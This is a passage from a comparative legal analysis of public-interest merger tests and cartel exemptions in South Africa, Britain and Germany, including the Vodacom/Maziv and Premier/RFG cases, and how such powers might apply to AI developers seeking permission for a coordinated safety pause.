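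The Commission recommended prohibiting the merger in August 2023, and the Tribunal did so on 29 October 2024. CIVH's own strategy documents were important evidence. TechCentral reported that they showed CIVH saw the deal partly as a way to stop Vodacom from building up a rival fibre company and starting a national price war. The Tribunal also worried that the merged group would disadvantage other mobile operators, which need fibre lines to carry traffic from their masts.

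The companies offered a long list of public benefits, such as fibre for poor areas, but the Tribunal discounted most of them. Some were already required by Vodacom's licences or the conditions of an earlier merger, and others would probably happen anyway as the market grew. The remaining benefits would be temporary, whereas the Tribunal expected the harm to competition to be permanent and to grow.

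The Tribunal also had a practical objection. The companies had promised to treat their rivals fairly, but someone would have to check this across a highly technical business for as long as the merged group existed. Odendaal's *Competition Tribunal publishes long-awaited Vodacom/Maziv reasons document* (2025) quotes the Tribunal's conclusion that the authorities could not effectively monitor or enforce the conditions. Germany avoids part of this problem by forbidding conditions that need continuous supervision.

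The companies appealed, and so did the minister, who wanted the deal to go ahead. Before the hearing in July 2025, the Commission agreed revised conditions with the companies and dropped its opposition. The Appeal Court still had to make its own decision, and could uphold, change or set aside the prohibition (Currency, *One last hurdle for Vodacom + Maziv*, 2025). On 14 August the court approved the merger with the revised conditions.

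Werksmans' *Evaluating the public interest effects of a merger* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the judgment, sets out how the court thinks section 12A should work. The authority first assesses the harm to competition and any offsetting gains in efficiency. It then assesses the public interest separately, taking the five grounds one at a time before adding up their effects, so several modest benefits may amount to a substantial one. Finally, if its conclusions on competition and the public interest conflict, it weighs one against the other. It can't do this mathematically, but it must at least provide "a rational explanation" for the result.

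The court added two limits. First, an effect counts only if it is specific to the merger, meaning that it would not happen without the merger and is closely enough related to it. Second, the list of five grounds is closed, so the authority must consider any other benefit in the competition assessment or leave it out.

The court held that the Tribunal had gone wrong on both points. The Tribunal had tried to fit conditions that benefited consumers under the five public-interest grounds, when it should have considered them in the competition half of the assessment. This seems right, because a cheap connection mainly benefits a poor household as a customer. Considering the conditions there also keeps the authority from counting the same benefit twice. The court also held that the Tribunal had misread the companies' strategy documents when it decided that most of the promised benefits would have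 arrived without the merger.

This second disagreement mattered more to the outcome, and the court's position on it is less convincing. According to Werksmans, the court had little doubt that the fibre lines and connections for schools and police stations "may not have been realised" without the approval. That is a low standard, because almost any investment might not happen. Under the Commission's guidelines, the question is whether an effect is more probable than not, and the Tribunal had answered it after hearing witnesses and cross-examination.

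Under the final commitments described in Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, Vodacom is to spend R60 billion to extend its 5G network to 90% of the population within five years. The group will also build fibre in townships and rural areas, and connect schools, clinics, libraries and police stations free of charge. The court said competition analysis must take place within the "normative framework of the Constitution", which gives weight to affordable services for people on low incomes.

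The judgment doesn't clearly break South Africa's record of never clearing an anticompetitive merger for public benefits, because the revised conditions were also meant to address the harm to competition. But it makes such a decision easier to imagine. The companies improved their offer after losing, and the Commission, which had first asked for the prohibition, no longer defended it. Other companies with doubtful mergers and large investment budgets could try the same approach.

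### Must every merger spread ownership?

The most disputed part of the test is the statute's fifth ground, which tells the authorities to consider a merger's effect on "the promotion of a greater spread of ownership". Suppose a white-owned manufacturer buys another white-owned manufacturer, keeps every worker and doesn't change prices. The merger doesn't change how equally ownership is spread. On each of the other four grounds, a merger with no effect passes.

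In its March 2024 guidelines, the Competition Commission reads the fifth public-interest ground as a "positive obligation" to spread ownership in every merger, and treats a failure to do so as a substantial effect that needs a remedy. The usual remedies are a share plan that gives a broad group of workers 5–10% of the company, or the sale of 5–25% to historically disadvantaged people. The Commission says the obligation also applies to mergers between foreign companies that must be notified in South Africa.

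The Commission relies on the purpose of the law. The Act's preamble calls for more South Africans to own part of the economy, and the explanatory note to the amendments says the amendments should make companies address unequal ownership "proactively". The constitution also allows special measures to advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. If ownership is already very unequal, a rule that only stops the inequality from growing would preserve most of it.

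Parliament told the authorities to "consider the effect" of a merger on all five grounds, and it is hard to see why the same words should create a duty for only one of them. The guidelines also aren't binding, although anyone applying the test must take them into account. Werksmans pointed out that the authorities could prohibit a merger that does no harm to competition or the public interest only because it doesn't increase black or worker ownership. This gives companies a reason to challenge the rule in court.

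The Vodacom judgment slightly supports the critics. If the authority has to add up the effects on all the grounds, a merger that creates many jobs but no new black shareholders could still be judged good for the public interest overall. But the court was not deciding whether every merger must spread ownership, and the Commission can answer that failing to spread it still counts against a merger when the effects are added up.

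In practice the Commission has become more flexible. In 2025 it reviewed the sale of Vantive, the kidney care business of the American company Baxter, to a foreign buyer. Shepstone & Wylie (2026), a law firm, reports that the Commission saw no need for ownership conditions, because neither company had a physical presence in South Africa and both earned only a tiny share of their worldwide turnover there. This is sensible, because companies with no workers in the country cannot set up a share plan for them, but it means the rule is less strict than the guidelines suggest.

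In February 2026 the Commission began offering companies confidential talks before they file a merger, including on public-interest issues. The talks are voluntary and non-binding, according to Deneys' *Pre-merger filing consultations*. They should make the result easier for the companies to predict, but they also move some of the bargaining to a stage that outsiders can't see.

### Counting promises and measuring effects

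The official figures mostly count decisions and promises. The Competition Commission's notices in the government gazette name the mergers it has approved with conditions each quarter (Competition Commission, 2026), and decisions in individual cases give amounts of money or numbers of jobs. As with the investment condition in Miba/Zollern, these figures can show whether a company has kept its word, but not what would have happened without the conditions.

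| Merger | Figure in the conditions | What might have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart/Massmart | About R240 million for local suppliers | Massmart would have bought many of the same goods |
| Burger King | At least R500 million of investment | A new owner would probably have opened some restaurants |
| Vodacom/Maziv | R60 billion to extend 5G | Licence duties and competition from MTN would have required part of it |

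The figures are more convincing for some kinds of promise than for others. Changes in ownership are the easiest to attribute to a condition. If workers held no shares before the merger and hold 5% afterwards, the condition very likely explains the change, because owners seldom give shares away. Some companies might have sold a stake to black investors later anyway, since other South African laws reward black ownership. Bans on job cuts are harder to assess, because they have a clear effect if the companies had already planned the cuts, as in the insurers' merger, and perhaps none if they hadn't. Investment promises are the weakest evidence, since a company can offer the authority a budget it has already approved. The guidelines try to prevent this by requiring that money for a supplier fund or new equipment come on top of earlier plans, but the company knows those plans much better than the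 Commission does.

Even a real change in ownership may bring workers little. A trust usually holds the shares for them and may have to borrow the purchase price. Suppose it borrows R100 million at 10% interest, and the shares pay R4 million a year in dividends. The interest is R10 million a year, so the debt grows and the workers get nothing. Without interest, the trust could repay the loan in 25 years, or sooner if it had bought the shares at a discount.

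In April 2026, the Competition Commission published a study of worker share plans that merger conditions had required between the financial years 2019/20 and 2022/23. The Commission questioned companies, trustees and unions, and it recommends interest-free loans, a discount on the shares and common principles for designing the plans. Germany's law does not require the government to study its own merger conditions and propose better ones.

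The Commission has also compared a forecast with the result. In 2018 the brewer SAB applied to take over the South African licences for Smirnoff ready-to-drink products and some other drinks from Diageo. The authorities approved this because they expected SAB's larger distribution network to get more Smirnoff into the shops, and thought this gain outweighed the loss of a competitor. Five years later the Commission found that Smirnoff's sales had grown faster than those of most rival brands. Comparing Smirnoff with its rivals only roughly accounts for what would have happened without the merger, but it is much better than looking at Smirnoff's sales alone. This forecast was about efficiency, but the same method would work for many promises about jobs or investment.

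### The cannery at Tulbagh

The authorities can also revoke an approval if a company gave incorrect information, obtained the approval by deceit or broke a condition. A dispute over fruit canning is now testing this power.

On 6 March 2026 the Tribunal approved the R6.5 billion merger of two food companies, Premier and RFG, on conditions about employment. At the end of July Premier announced that it would close a cannery in Tulbagh, in the Western Cape. The cannery employed more than 400 people, plus seasonal workers, and bought from about 200 fruit growers. It is one of only two fruit canneries in the country, according to PressPortal's *Competition Commission applies to revoke Premier-RFG merger approval over undisclosed closure plans* (2026).

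After a union complained, the Commission investigated. It alleges that the companies discussed closing the cannery before the merger was approved but told the authorities they were not considering any closures. On 6 October it asked the Tribunal to revoke the approval, which would force Premier to undo or sell the acquisition. The Tribunal could also fine Premier up to 10% of its turnover, or just over R2.1 billion, if it finds that the company broke the rules. allAfrica's *Competition Commission Calls for Premier Group's R6.5bn Rhodes Merger to Be Canned* (2026) reports that Premier maintains it complied.

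A threat this large should make other companies more careful about what they tell the Commission. But it may come too late for Tulbagh, because revoking the merger won't bring the cannery back once the workers have left and the growers have replaced their trees. The Labour Court also rejected the union's request to stop the job losses, because it found that Premier had followed due process in negotiating voluntary severance packages (Bizcommunity's *Labour Court rejects union bid to stop job losses at Tulbagh cannery*).

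The Commission has also proposed changing its procedure for suspected breaches of merger conditions. The change would shift the burden of proof to the merged company, according to a June 2026 Werksmans article on Polity. That seems fair for conditions such as headcount, since the company has the payroll records.

### A constitutional aim and a negotiated price

Business lawyers and consultants complain most about uncertainty. ThinkSet (2025), a consultancy's magazine, argued that the revised guidelines were "sowing ambiguity" and could do significant damage to the economy. The Commission assesses "substantial" effects case by case and gives no formula for weighing jobs against prices. Vodacom waited almost four years for an answer, longer than a smaller company could have waited, and each body that ruled gave a different one.

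The test could plausibly deter a lot of investment, but this is unproven and much harder to measure, because a foreign company that decides not to bid leaves no record. Large foreign buyers still come. In 2025 the French broadcaster Canal+ took over MultiChoice, South Africa's main pay-television company, and accepted conditions on jobs, black ownership and spending on local programmes. South Africa has also had years of slow growth and power cuts, which probably worry investors more than a 5% share plan does.

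There is better evidence for the complaint about bargaining, and some of it comes from the authorities. In its note for the OECD, South Africa warned that companies may keep raising their offer until the authorities accept it. PepsiCo did this when it bought the food company Pioneer in a merger that did no substantial harm to competition. Companies may also ask to change their promises later, and PepsiCo's case returned to the Tribunal in 2024. And they may pay for the promises with the profits from higher prices. Suppose a merger lets a broadband company charge a million households R20 more a month, which adds up to R240 million a year. It could spend R100 million of that on connecting schools and keep the other R140 million. Its customers would have paid for the connections without a vote by them or by parliament.

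The defence of this policy starts with apartheid law, which for decades kept most of the population from owning significant businesses. A merger policy based only on prices would leave the resulting pattern of ownership in place. In its *Mediclinic* judgment, which the Commission quotes at length, the Constitutional Court told the competition authorities always to keep in mind the purpose of changing that pattern. Taxes and public spending could also serve this purpose, but they don't give people a share in the companies. Mergers are a practical time to act because ownership is already changing.

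Defenders can also point to the procedure. A statute sets out the grounds, the Commission has published how it applies them, and the Tribunal gave 374 pages of public reasons for prohibiting the Vodacom deal. Companies, unions and the minister can appeal. The public got much less than this when Peter Mandelson cleared Lloyds–HBOS.

The defence of the aim and the hearings is strong, but the defence of the settlements is weaker. The companies, the Commission and the minister negotiated Vodacom's revised conditions after the Tribunal had finished its hearings. Those conditions changed the outcome but never faced the kind of questioning that the earlier offers had failed. The Tribunal could have examined the new offer before the court ruled on it. The extra months would have been a short delay in a case that had already taken more than three years.

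### If safety were a listed ground

South African law might already cover some dangers from AI. The Commission includes pollution and carbon emissions under the "sector or region" ground, although the statute doesn't mention them. Its guidelines treat an effect as substantial if it would be irreversible, or if the industry affects constitutional rights. A merger that gave a careless company control of a dangerous AI system could therefore qualify under this ground if it threatened a particular region or industry. But the Appeal Court has said that anything outside the five grounds belongs in the competition half of the test, where harm to people who aren't customers has little weight. Parliament would do better to add safety to the list than to rely on the Commission to interpret the existing grounds broadly.

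The authority would then have to examine safety in every AI merger above the thresholds, without waiting for a minister to intervene. After some years, developers could tell from its decisions what controls on access to their models it expected from a buyer. Many of the reviews would be pointless, since most companies that use AI sell things like invoicing software. The authority would also need different staff, because people who can estimate job losses in a supermarket chain can't necessarily tell whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

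Parliament would have to specify in the statute whether a merger must improve safety or only avoid making it worse, a question South Africa left open for ownership. If every merger had to improve safety, even two merging makers of invoicing software would have to offer something, and they would offer whatever was cheapest.

The risk that companies will simply buy merger approval is more serious with safety commitments than with ownership commitments. When a company gives its workers 5% of its shares, the transfer itself fulfills part of the law's purpose, whereas a payment for safety is only a means to an end. Suppose a leading AI developer wants to buy its closest rival and offers $500 million for independent safety research. The sum would look impressive in a decision, and the company might recover it by charging its users more. Even if the research were excellent, the merged company's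 own models could still be just as dangerous as before, with one fewer competitor to draw attention to the danger.

Some South African rules would limit this. The Commission wants a remedy to address the particular harm it has found, so a developer with poor security would have to fix its security and could not pay for university posts instead. The Tribunal gave Vodacom no credit for duties it already had under its licences, and it could likewise give a developer no credit for promising to run tests that the law already required. The power to revoke an approval would give companies a strong reason not to hide bad test results. But a buyer can copy a model within hours of taking control, and a later order might not recover every copy, so the authority would have to check the most important conditions before an AI deal closed.

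## Which powers can permit agreements between rivals?

Britain and South Africa let a minister permit agreements between rivals that would otherwise break the cartel prohibition. Germany had a similar power until 2005 but used it only four times. British ministers have used theirs for nuclear submarines, for supermarkets during the COVID-19 pandemic and for the Premier League's television contracts. South African ministers have used theirs for hospitals, electricity, ports and exports. These powers fit a coordinated pause much better than merger overrides do, because they can cover a whole industry and end when the danger ends. But there is very little evidence on whether the agreements did what ministers hoped.

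### Why a merger power stops short of a contract

If two AI developers sign a contract to delay training their next models, they have not merged, because each keeps its own owners, managers and staff. Section 42 lets the German minister authorise only mergers that the Bundeskartellamt has prohibited, so it does not cover this contract. The contract comes under the cartel prohibition, and any exception has to come from that part of the law.

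The developers could try to get round this by moving their research into a joint venture, as Miba and Zollern did with their bearings businesses, but the joint venture might outlast the danger by years.

### Britain's exclusion orders

Under paragraph 7 of Schedule 3 to Britain's *Competition Act 1998*, a minister can make an order excluding an agreement, or a class of agreements, from the Act's Chapter I prohibition on cartels. The minister must be satisfied that there are "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The Act doesn't list the acceptable reasons, so a minister could rely on AI safety without changing the law. The minister can limit the order to certain circumstances, and can backdate it so that the law treats the agreement as if the prohibition had never applied. A parallel power covers the rule against abusing a dominant position.

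Parliament has little control over these orders. UK Parliament's *Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020*, the official record of an order from December 2020, shows that it followed the "negative" procedure, under which an order stands unless either House votes against it. The order took effect on 11 January 2021, but the joint committee that checks such orders didn't draw it to the special attention of both Houses until 10 February. Both Houses must approve a new public-interest ground for mergers, so a British minister needs less support from Parliament to permit a cartel than to add such a ground. Paragraph 7 also doesn't require the minister to ask the competition authority how much harm the agreement would do.

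Several orders concern defence. *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2006* permitted agreements on maintaining and repairing the navy's surface warships. A 2007 order covered guided weapons and also lifted the rule on dominant companies. The 2008 order on nuclear submarines has stricter conditions. A company can use it only if it has one of the listed skills, such as building reactors, and a contract with the minister names it as a participant. The agreement must also serve the country's essential security interests.

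The state has unusual protection in these cases because it is also the customer. If submarine builders use their agreement to raise prices, the Ministry of Defence pays the higher prices and so has good reason to notice. The users of an AI model would have no comparable role in an agreement between developers. The warship and submarine orders also had no end date, so each lasts until a minister revokes it. For example, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Revocation Order 2011* withdrew the weapons order after four years.

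### The groceries order of March 2020

In March 2020, shoppers were emptying supermarket shelves faster than shops could restock them. The minister signed *The Competition Act 1998 (Groceries) (Coronavirus) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2020* at 1 p.m. on 27 March and laid it before Parliament ninety minutes later. It took effect the next day and applied to agreements made since 1 March, which protected companies that had already started to cooperate.

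The order listed eight things that retailers and their suppliers could do together:

- limit how much of a product each customer could buy
- share staff and facilities
- coordinate which products they offered
- exchange information on stocks and shortages
- exchange information on delivery and storage services
- help particular groups, such as critical workers and people at high medical risk
- coordinate opening hours and temporary closures
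- supply areas that were especially likely to run short

Delivery and storage companies had a separate, shorter list of permitted agreements. No company could share information on costs or prices under the order. Two supermarkets could agree to sell each customer no more than two packets of pasta, for example, but could not tell each other what they had paid for it. Each agreement also had to be meant to prevent or reduce a disruption caused by the coronavirus, and could not restrict competition in any other way.

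Companies had 14 days to give the minister the names of the parties, the nature and date of the agreement, and the groceries it covered. The minister had to publish a register of these agreements. The order required no other record-keeping. Companies did not have to take minutes or let an official attend their meetings, so outsiders could learn that an agreement existed but not what the companies had said to each other.

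The order had no fixed end date. Once the minister thought there was no longer a significant disruption or threat of one, they had to announce the exemption's end at least 28 days ahead. The government revoked the order on 8 October 2020. According to TSO's entry for the *Amendment and Revocation* order (2020), the revoking order also corrected defects in four of the pandemic exemptions, which suggests officials had drafted them quickly. A second groceries order followed that winter and lasted until 29 July 2021. Similar orders for health services in England and ferries across the Solent also ended that day. One for dairy produce had lasted less than five months.

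This is a good model in some ways. The list of activities was narrow, the ban on discussing prices was clear, and the government did end the exemption. It also shows that an exclusion order can cover agreements to sell less, since rationing and shop closures both restrict supply. But it relied heavily on companies to stay within the list, which would be harder to do in a pause because every participant would want to know how far its rivals had got.

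### A plan that waits for an emergency

Fuel companies have a different arrangement, agreed with the government in advance. Under *The Competition Act 1998 (Public Policy Exclusion) Order 2012*, the minister and the companies can sign a protocol on how to distribute fuel in a shortage. The protocol takes effect only when the minister decides that there is a significant disruption or the threat of one, and it stays in effect only while the disruption lasts.

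The business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, activated it in September 2021, when a shortage of lorry drivers and then panic buying left some petrol stations without fuel. This allowed the companies to share information to improve supply, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain suspends competition law for fuel sector* (2021). Simmons & Simmons' *Panic at the pumps* explains that this required no new legislation because the 2012 order was already in place.

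AI developers could prepare a pause in the same way. They would agree in advance which work to stop, and a public official would decide when the pause starts and ends. Parliament, outside experts and customers could examine the plan before an emergency, which they could not do with the ground that ministers added for Lloyds–HBOS. It would be harder to tell when a pause is needed than when fuel is short, because anyone can see a queue at a petrol station, but the evidence that a model has become dangerous might be a test result that its developer doesn't want to share.

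The Premier League's case shows how loosely ministers can read the test of "exceptional and compelling" reasons. In 2021 the league asked for an exclusion so that it could renew its British television contracts for three years without inviting rival bids. According to Wiggin's *Government publishes Competition Act 1998 (Football Broadcasting Rights) (Public Policy Exclusion) Order* (2021), the league cited the pandemic's financial damage to football, and the minister agreed. The government could have given money to the struggling lower-league clubs instead. If lost football revenue is exceptional enough, almost any large industry could probably make a case in a bad year.

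### Germany's four authorised cartels

Germany's old power was in section 8 of the GWB. The minister could permit a cartel if restricting competition was exceptionally necessary for overriding reasons of the whole economy and the common good, or if most companies in an industry faced an immediate threat to their survival. Budzinski and Stöhr (2020), in *Ministererlaubnis für Kartellfälle*, list every use:

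| Cartel | What the companies agreed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Flour mills (1955) | Quotas, rebates, prices and limits on capacity, to reduce excess capacity | Ended in 1971; permission was temporary from the start |
| Heavy fuel oil (1959) | To base German prices on the world price, for the sake of the coal industry | Collapsed within a year |
| Cigarette advertising (1971) | To reduce and then stop television advertising, for public health | A statutory ban replaced it in 1975 |
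| Drug samples (1981) | To limit free samples, for safety and lower health costs | A statute replaced it in 1986 |

(The date for the mills must be when their arrangement began, because the GWB took effect only in 1958.)

Budzinski and Stöhr consider this record even more disappointing than that of the authorised mergers, though they have less data on it. The mills and the coal industry were declining because of changes in demand and technology. A cartel couldn't reverse those changes and could only slow the decline at customers' expense. Limiting free drug samples probably suited the manufacturers, since the samples slightly offset the high prices of their medicines.

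The cigarette agreement is the most interesting of the four for AI, and the only one in which Budzinski and Stöhr think less competition could plausibly have served the public aim. If each company advertises mainly to keep up with the others, all of them can stop together without losing customers to each other. But Budzinski and Stöhr suspect that the companies agreed because they hoped to avoid a ban, and conclude that parliament should simply have passed one in 1971. If that was the companies' motive, they gained four years at most. An immediate ban was the right answer if parliament was ready to act, but an agreement can be useful in the years before a legislature is ready. AI developers who propose an agreement could also want either to escape a competitive race or to avoid regulation, and a minister would struggle to tell which.

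The government gave its reasons for abolishing the power in a bill (Deutscher Bundestag, 2004). Ministers had used it only four times, and not since 1984. More importantly, EU competition law now took priority over national law for any agreement with effects across borders, so a German minister could no longer permit such an agreement. For purely local agreements, the government could hardly imagine a public interest strong enough to justify a cartel. Parliament repealed section 8 in 2005.

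Budzinski and Stöhr point out that the government was inconsistent. It treated rare use as proof that the cartel power was useless, but has defended ministerial authorisation of mergers as harmless because ministers rarely use it. This is a fair criticism of the first reason, but the second reason applied only to agreements, because the new EU rules did not change German merger control.

That reason still matters, because Germany couldn't solve the problem of a coordinated pause by bringing section 8 back. The leading AI developers sell throughout the EU, so their agreement would have to satisfy Article 101. Article 101 exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical or economic progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. An agreement that mainly protects people who aren't customers fits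 this exception badly.

### Is an authorised cartel less harmful than an authorised merger?

Budzinski and Stöhr nevertheless argue that, if a minister must permit some harm to competition, a cartel is usually the better choice. Permission for a cartel can expire, and the companies, which are still separate, can then compete again. A merged company has usually combined its offices, staff and systems, and the law has no procedure for separating them if the promised benefit never arrives. A cartel can also be limited to one matter, such as advertising, while merged companies stop competing on everything. For these reasons, Budzinski and Stöhr would consider replacing the power to permit mergers with a power to permit cartels, but only with strict safeguards. Without those, they would prefer that ministers had neither power.

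The argument about duration is strong, as Lloyds–HBOS showed, but a cartel that can end may still last for years. The German millers kept their cartel until 1971, and the drug companies got a three-year extension. Companies that profit from a permission will ask to extend it, and they will know better than the minister whether they still need it.

The argument about scope is less certain. A merger seldom involves more than two companies, while a cartel tends to include most of the market. Budzinski and Stöhr accept this but reply that a minister sees only mergers the Bundeskartellamt found harmful enough to prohibit. Those usually affect the whole market too, so the difference in scope may be small. They also warn that agreeing on one matter can make it easier for companies to coordinate on others without discussing them. For example, AI developers who meet every month to compare safety tests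 may soon have a good idea of each other's release dates, even if nobody mentions them.

A temporary agreement also probably couldn't have replaced many of the mergers. Budzinski and Stöhr suggest that one might have worked for EDEKA and Kaiser's Tengelmann. They report that EDEKA dismissed many of its own employees after the takeover, which two separate companies would have had less reason to do. But Kaiser's Tengelmann was losing money, and it isn't clear why its owner would have kept funding it. The Greifswald hospitals are a better example, and the only authorised merger that Budzinski and Stöhr count as a clear success. The hospitals mainly needed to pool their beds and patients so that Greifswald could remain a university hospital, and they could perhaps have done that by contract.

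An agreement to pause AI work could collapse, as cartels tend to. The fuel oil cartel collapsed because its members wanted different things. Economists usually welcome such a collapse because it lowers prices for customers. But if a safety agreement collapses, the companies resume the dangerous work, possibly in a hurry to make up for lost time. So besides permission to cooperate, a pause needs somebody to check that the companies keep to the agreement, or each will fear that the others are cheating.

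Budzinski and Stöhr use animal welfare to illustrate a further weakness of agreements on permanent safety standards. If all chicken farmers agree on a minimum amount of space per bird and stop competing on price, none of them has much reason to offer more than the minimum. Customers who would have paid for better conditions can no longer reward a farmer who provides them. The Dutch competition authority examined such a scheme, the "Chicken of Tomorrow", and found that it would mainly have moved money from consumers to producers. This objection applies less to a short pause, because the companies go back to competing on safety afterwards.

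On balance, the case for authorised cartels holds when their aim is temporary. If a pause proves unnecessary, customers will have waited some months for a better model, and the participants may have fallen behind developers outside the agreement. Both harms matter, but the delay to customers is much easier to put right than an unnecessary merger.

### South Africa's exemptions

South Africa has two routes, both in section 10 of the Competition Act. Companies can apply to the Competition Commission to exempt an agreement. Apart from special rules for intellectual property and professional associations, they must show that the agreement is necessary for one of the objectives listed in the Act. These are:

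- exports
- the entry and growth of small, medium-sized and black-owned businesses
- a change in capacity to stop an industry's decline
- the development, growth, transformation or stability of an industry that the minister has designated
- gains in competitiveness and efficiency that promote employment or industrial expansion

In 2010, for example, the Commission let oil companies cooperate to meet the extra demand for fuel during the football World Cup.

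Since 2019, the minister has also been able to issue block exemptions, which cover a whole category of agreements without firms having to apply. The minister must consult the Commission, and the exemption must serve the purposes of the Act. According to Webber Wentzel's *A walk around the block*, the first exemption was issued in March 2020 and let healthcare companies work together against COVID-19. Banks, hotels and shopping centres soon got exemptions too.

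These exemptions began as an emergency tool, but later ones have dealt with slower problems. One from 2023 lets energy suppliers cooperate to relieve the national grid, and another covers energy users. Since January 2026 the department has decided case by case which industries qualify as users in distress, after consulting the energy regulator (acts.co.za's *Competition Act* (2026)). In May 2025 the minister added an exemption for ports, railways and important roads (Fasken's *Block exemption regulations for ports, rail and key feeder road corridors* (2025)). An exemption for the sugar industry goes further, since the draft allowed cooperation even on methods of setting prices (Baker McKenzie's *Invitation for the public to comment on the Draft Block Exemption* (2025)). Small businesses have an exemption that lasts ten years.

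The most carefully designed exemption is the Department of Trade, Industry and Competition's *Block Exemption for the Promotion of Exports, 2025*, which the minister issued in December 2025 in response to changes in foreign tariffs. Exporters may share shipping costs, finance infrastructure and market their goods together, but they must first send the Commission the terms of their agreement and get written confirmation that the exemption covers it. The Commission can add safeguards. The companies must keep records of their meetings, letters and exchanges of sensitive information, and the Commission can request these records at any time. In some agricultural markets they can share figures on export prices and volumes, but only in aggregate and through an independent third party. Small and black-owned firms must have the chance to take part, including in the negotiations.

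The Commission can revoke its confirmation if the companies gave false information, went beyond the exemption or broke a safeguard, or if the reason for it no longer exists. The exemption lasts five years unless the minister extends it. If the Commission misses its deadline of 30 business days, or 60 with an extension, the agreement counts as confirmed, a rule that would be dangerous in an AI case.

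AI safety isn't among the objectives for individual applications. If a new model could break into payment systems, a developer might argue that a pause was necessary for the stability of a designated industry, such as banking, but that argument would cover only some of the dangers. The block exemption is more promising, because the Act's purposes include the social and economic welfare of South Africans, and the power was already used in the healthcare exemption to protect people from a physical danger. But Webber Wentzel warn against using it for broader political aims. They report objections that a draft exemption for setting healthcare tariffs, which would create new bodies under the health department, may go beyond what the Act allows. A minister who tried to set up an AI safety regulator this way would probably face the same objection.

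### Cooperation against a temporary danger

| | Britain | Germany (until 2005) | South Africa (block exemptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Months for groceries; no end date for warships or submarines | Temporary, with extensions | Five years for exports, ten for small businesses; extendable |
| **Transparency** | Published order; a public register for groceries | No independent expert opinion required | Published rules; no public register for exports |
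| **Supervision** | Companies reported grocery agreements afterwards | Minister approved each cartel | Commission confirms export agreements first and can inspect records |
| **Reversibility** | Minister can revoke the order | Permission expired, or a statute replaced it | Commission can revoke a confirmation; minister can allow time to wind down |

Britain's power is the fastest and the least supervised. South Africa's rules for exporters are slower but give the authority much more control over what the companies do, and they are the only ones in the table that guarantee smaller rivals a chance to join. That guarantee would matter in AI, where a pause agreed among the leading companies could otherwise keep everyone else behind them. Germany's old power had one clear gap, which was that the Monopolies Commission gave no opinion on cartels, although it does on mergers.

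None of these systems has produced good evidence of results. The British government prepared no impact assessment for the March 2020 groceries order, understandably given the hurry, but the order didn't require a later review either. Shops' shelves filled up again that spring, but they might have done so without the order once people had stocked up at home. In the 2021 fuel shortage, soldiers were soon driving tankers too, so it is hard to say how much the shared information helped. South Africa's export exemption is too new to judge. An official told a public webinar that it would not benefit exporters unless they made full use of it, according to the South African Government's *Trade, Industry and Competition urges SA companies to take advantage of Export*.

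The most useful model for a coordinated pause would combine Britain's dormant fuel protocol with the South African rules on prior approval, records and revocation. The groceries order adds a public register and a short list of permitted activities. But each country's permission would exempt developers only from its own law, so those that sell worldwide would need permission in every large market where the pause might be illegal. They would also need a better rule for ending the pause. The British minister could see when food was back on the shelves, but a pause in AI development might look equally successful whether it had prevented a disaster or there had never been any danger.

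## What would happen if AI companies sought permission to slow down or merge for safety?

In 2026 leading AI companies asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", and four customers sued over an alleged slowdown pact. A British minister could permit a six-month pause by order, and a South African minister probably could too. A German minister could permit only a merger, and would lose that power under EU rules if the companies were large. Britain also has the power best suited to stopping a buyer who plans to dismantle a laboratory's safety work. But no country's permission protects a company from courts elsewhere, so a legal duty to stop would be more useful than permission to agree on a pause.

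### The request and the reply

In a June 2026 essay about AI systems that could design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argued that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, and is also the kind of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had already said that he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

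Dario Amodei made a more specific request in his essay of 12 September. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that he wrote that the government need not join the talks between developers but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

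President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". His administration used the phrase "moat-digging", which implies that the companies want to keep newcomers out. This charge is only partly convincing, because a pause binds only the companies that join it, and an outsider could gain ground while the leading companies paused. But with a broad exemption from competition law, the leading companies could agree on tests that only a rich company can afford, and then urge customers and governments to require them.

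Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the companies' sincerity because they were asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits themselves (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are compatible, because Congress might take years to regulate and the companies think the danger is close. Still, once they had an exemption, they would have less reason to lobby for a law. Germany's cigarette makers may have agreed to stop television advertising for that reason.

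### What each proposal would protect

Amodei's waiver, as he worded it, would let developers discuss a danger but would not clearly let them agree to stop work because of it. The broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown that Law360 describes would go much further.

Some senators wanted something narrower. On 23 July Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, together with two members of the House. Under this bill, developers could share information, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists the six risks that would justify this:

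- theft or military use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee an AI system or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks
- weak protection against unauthorised access, if it creates one of these risks or one of the four countries directs the access

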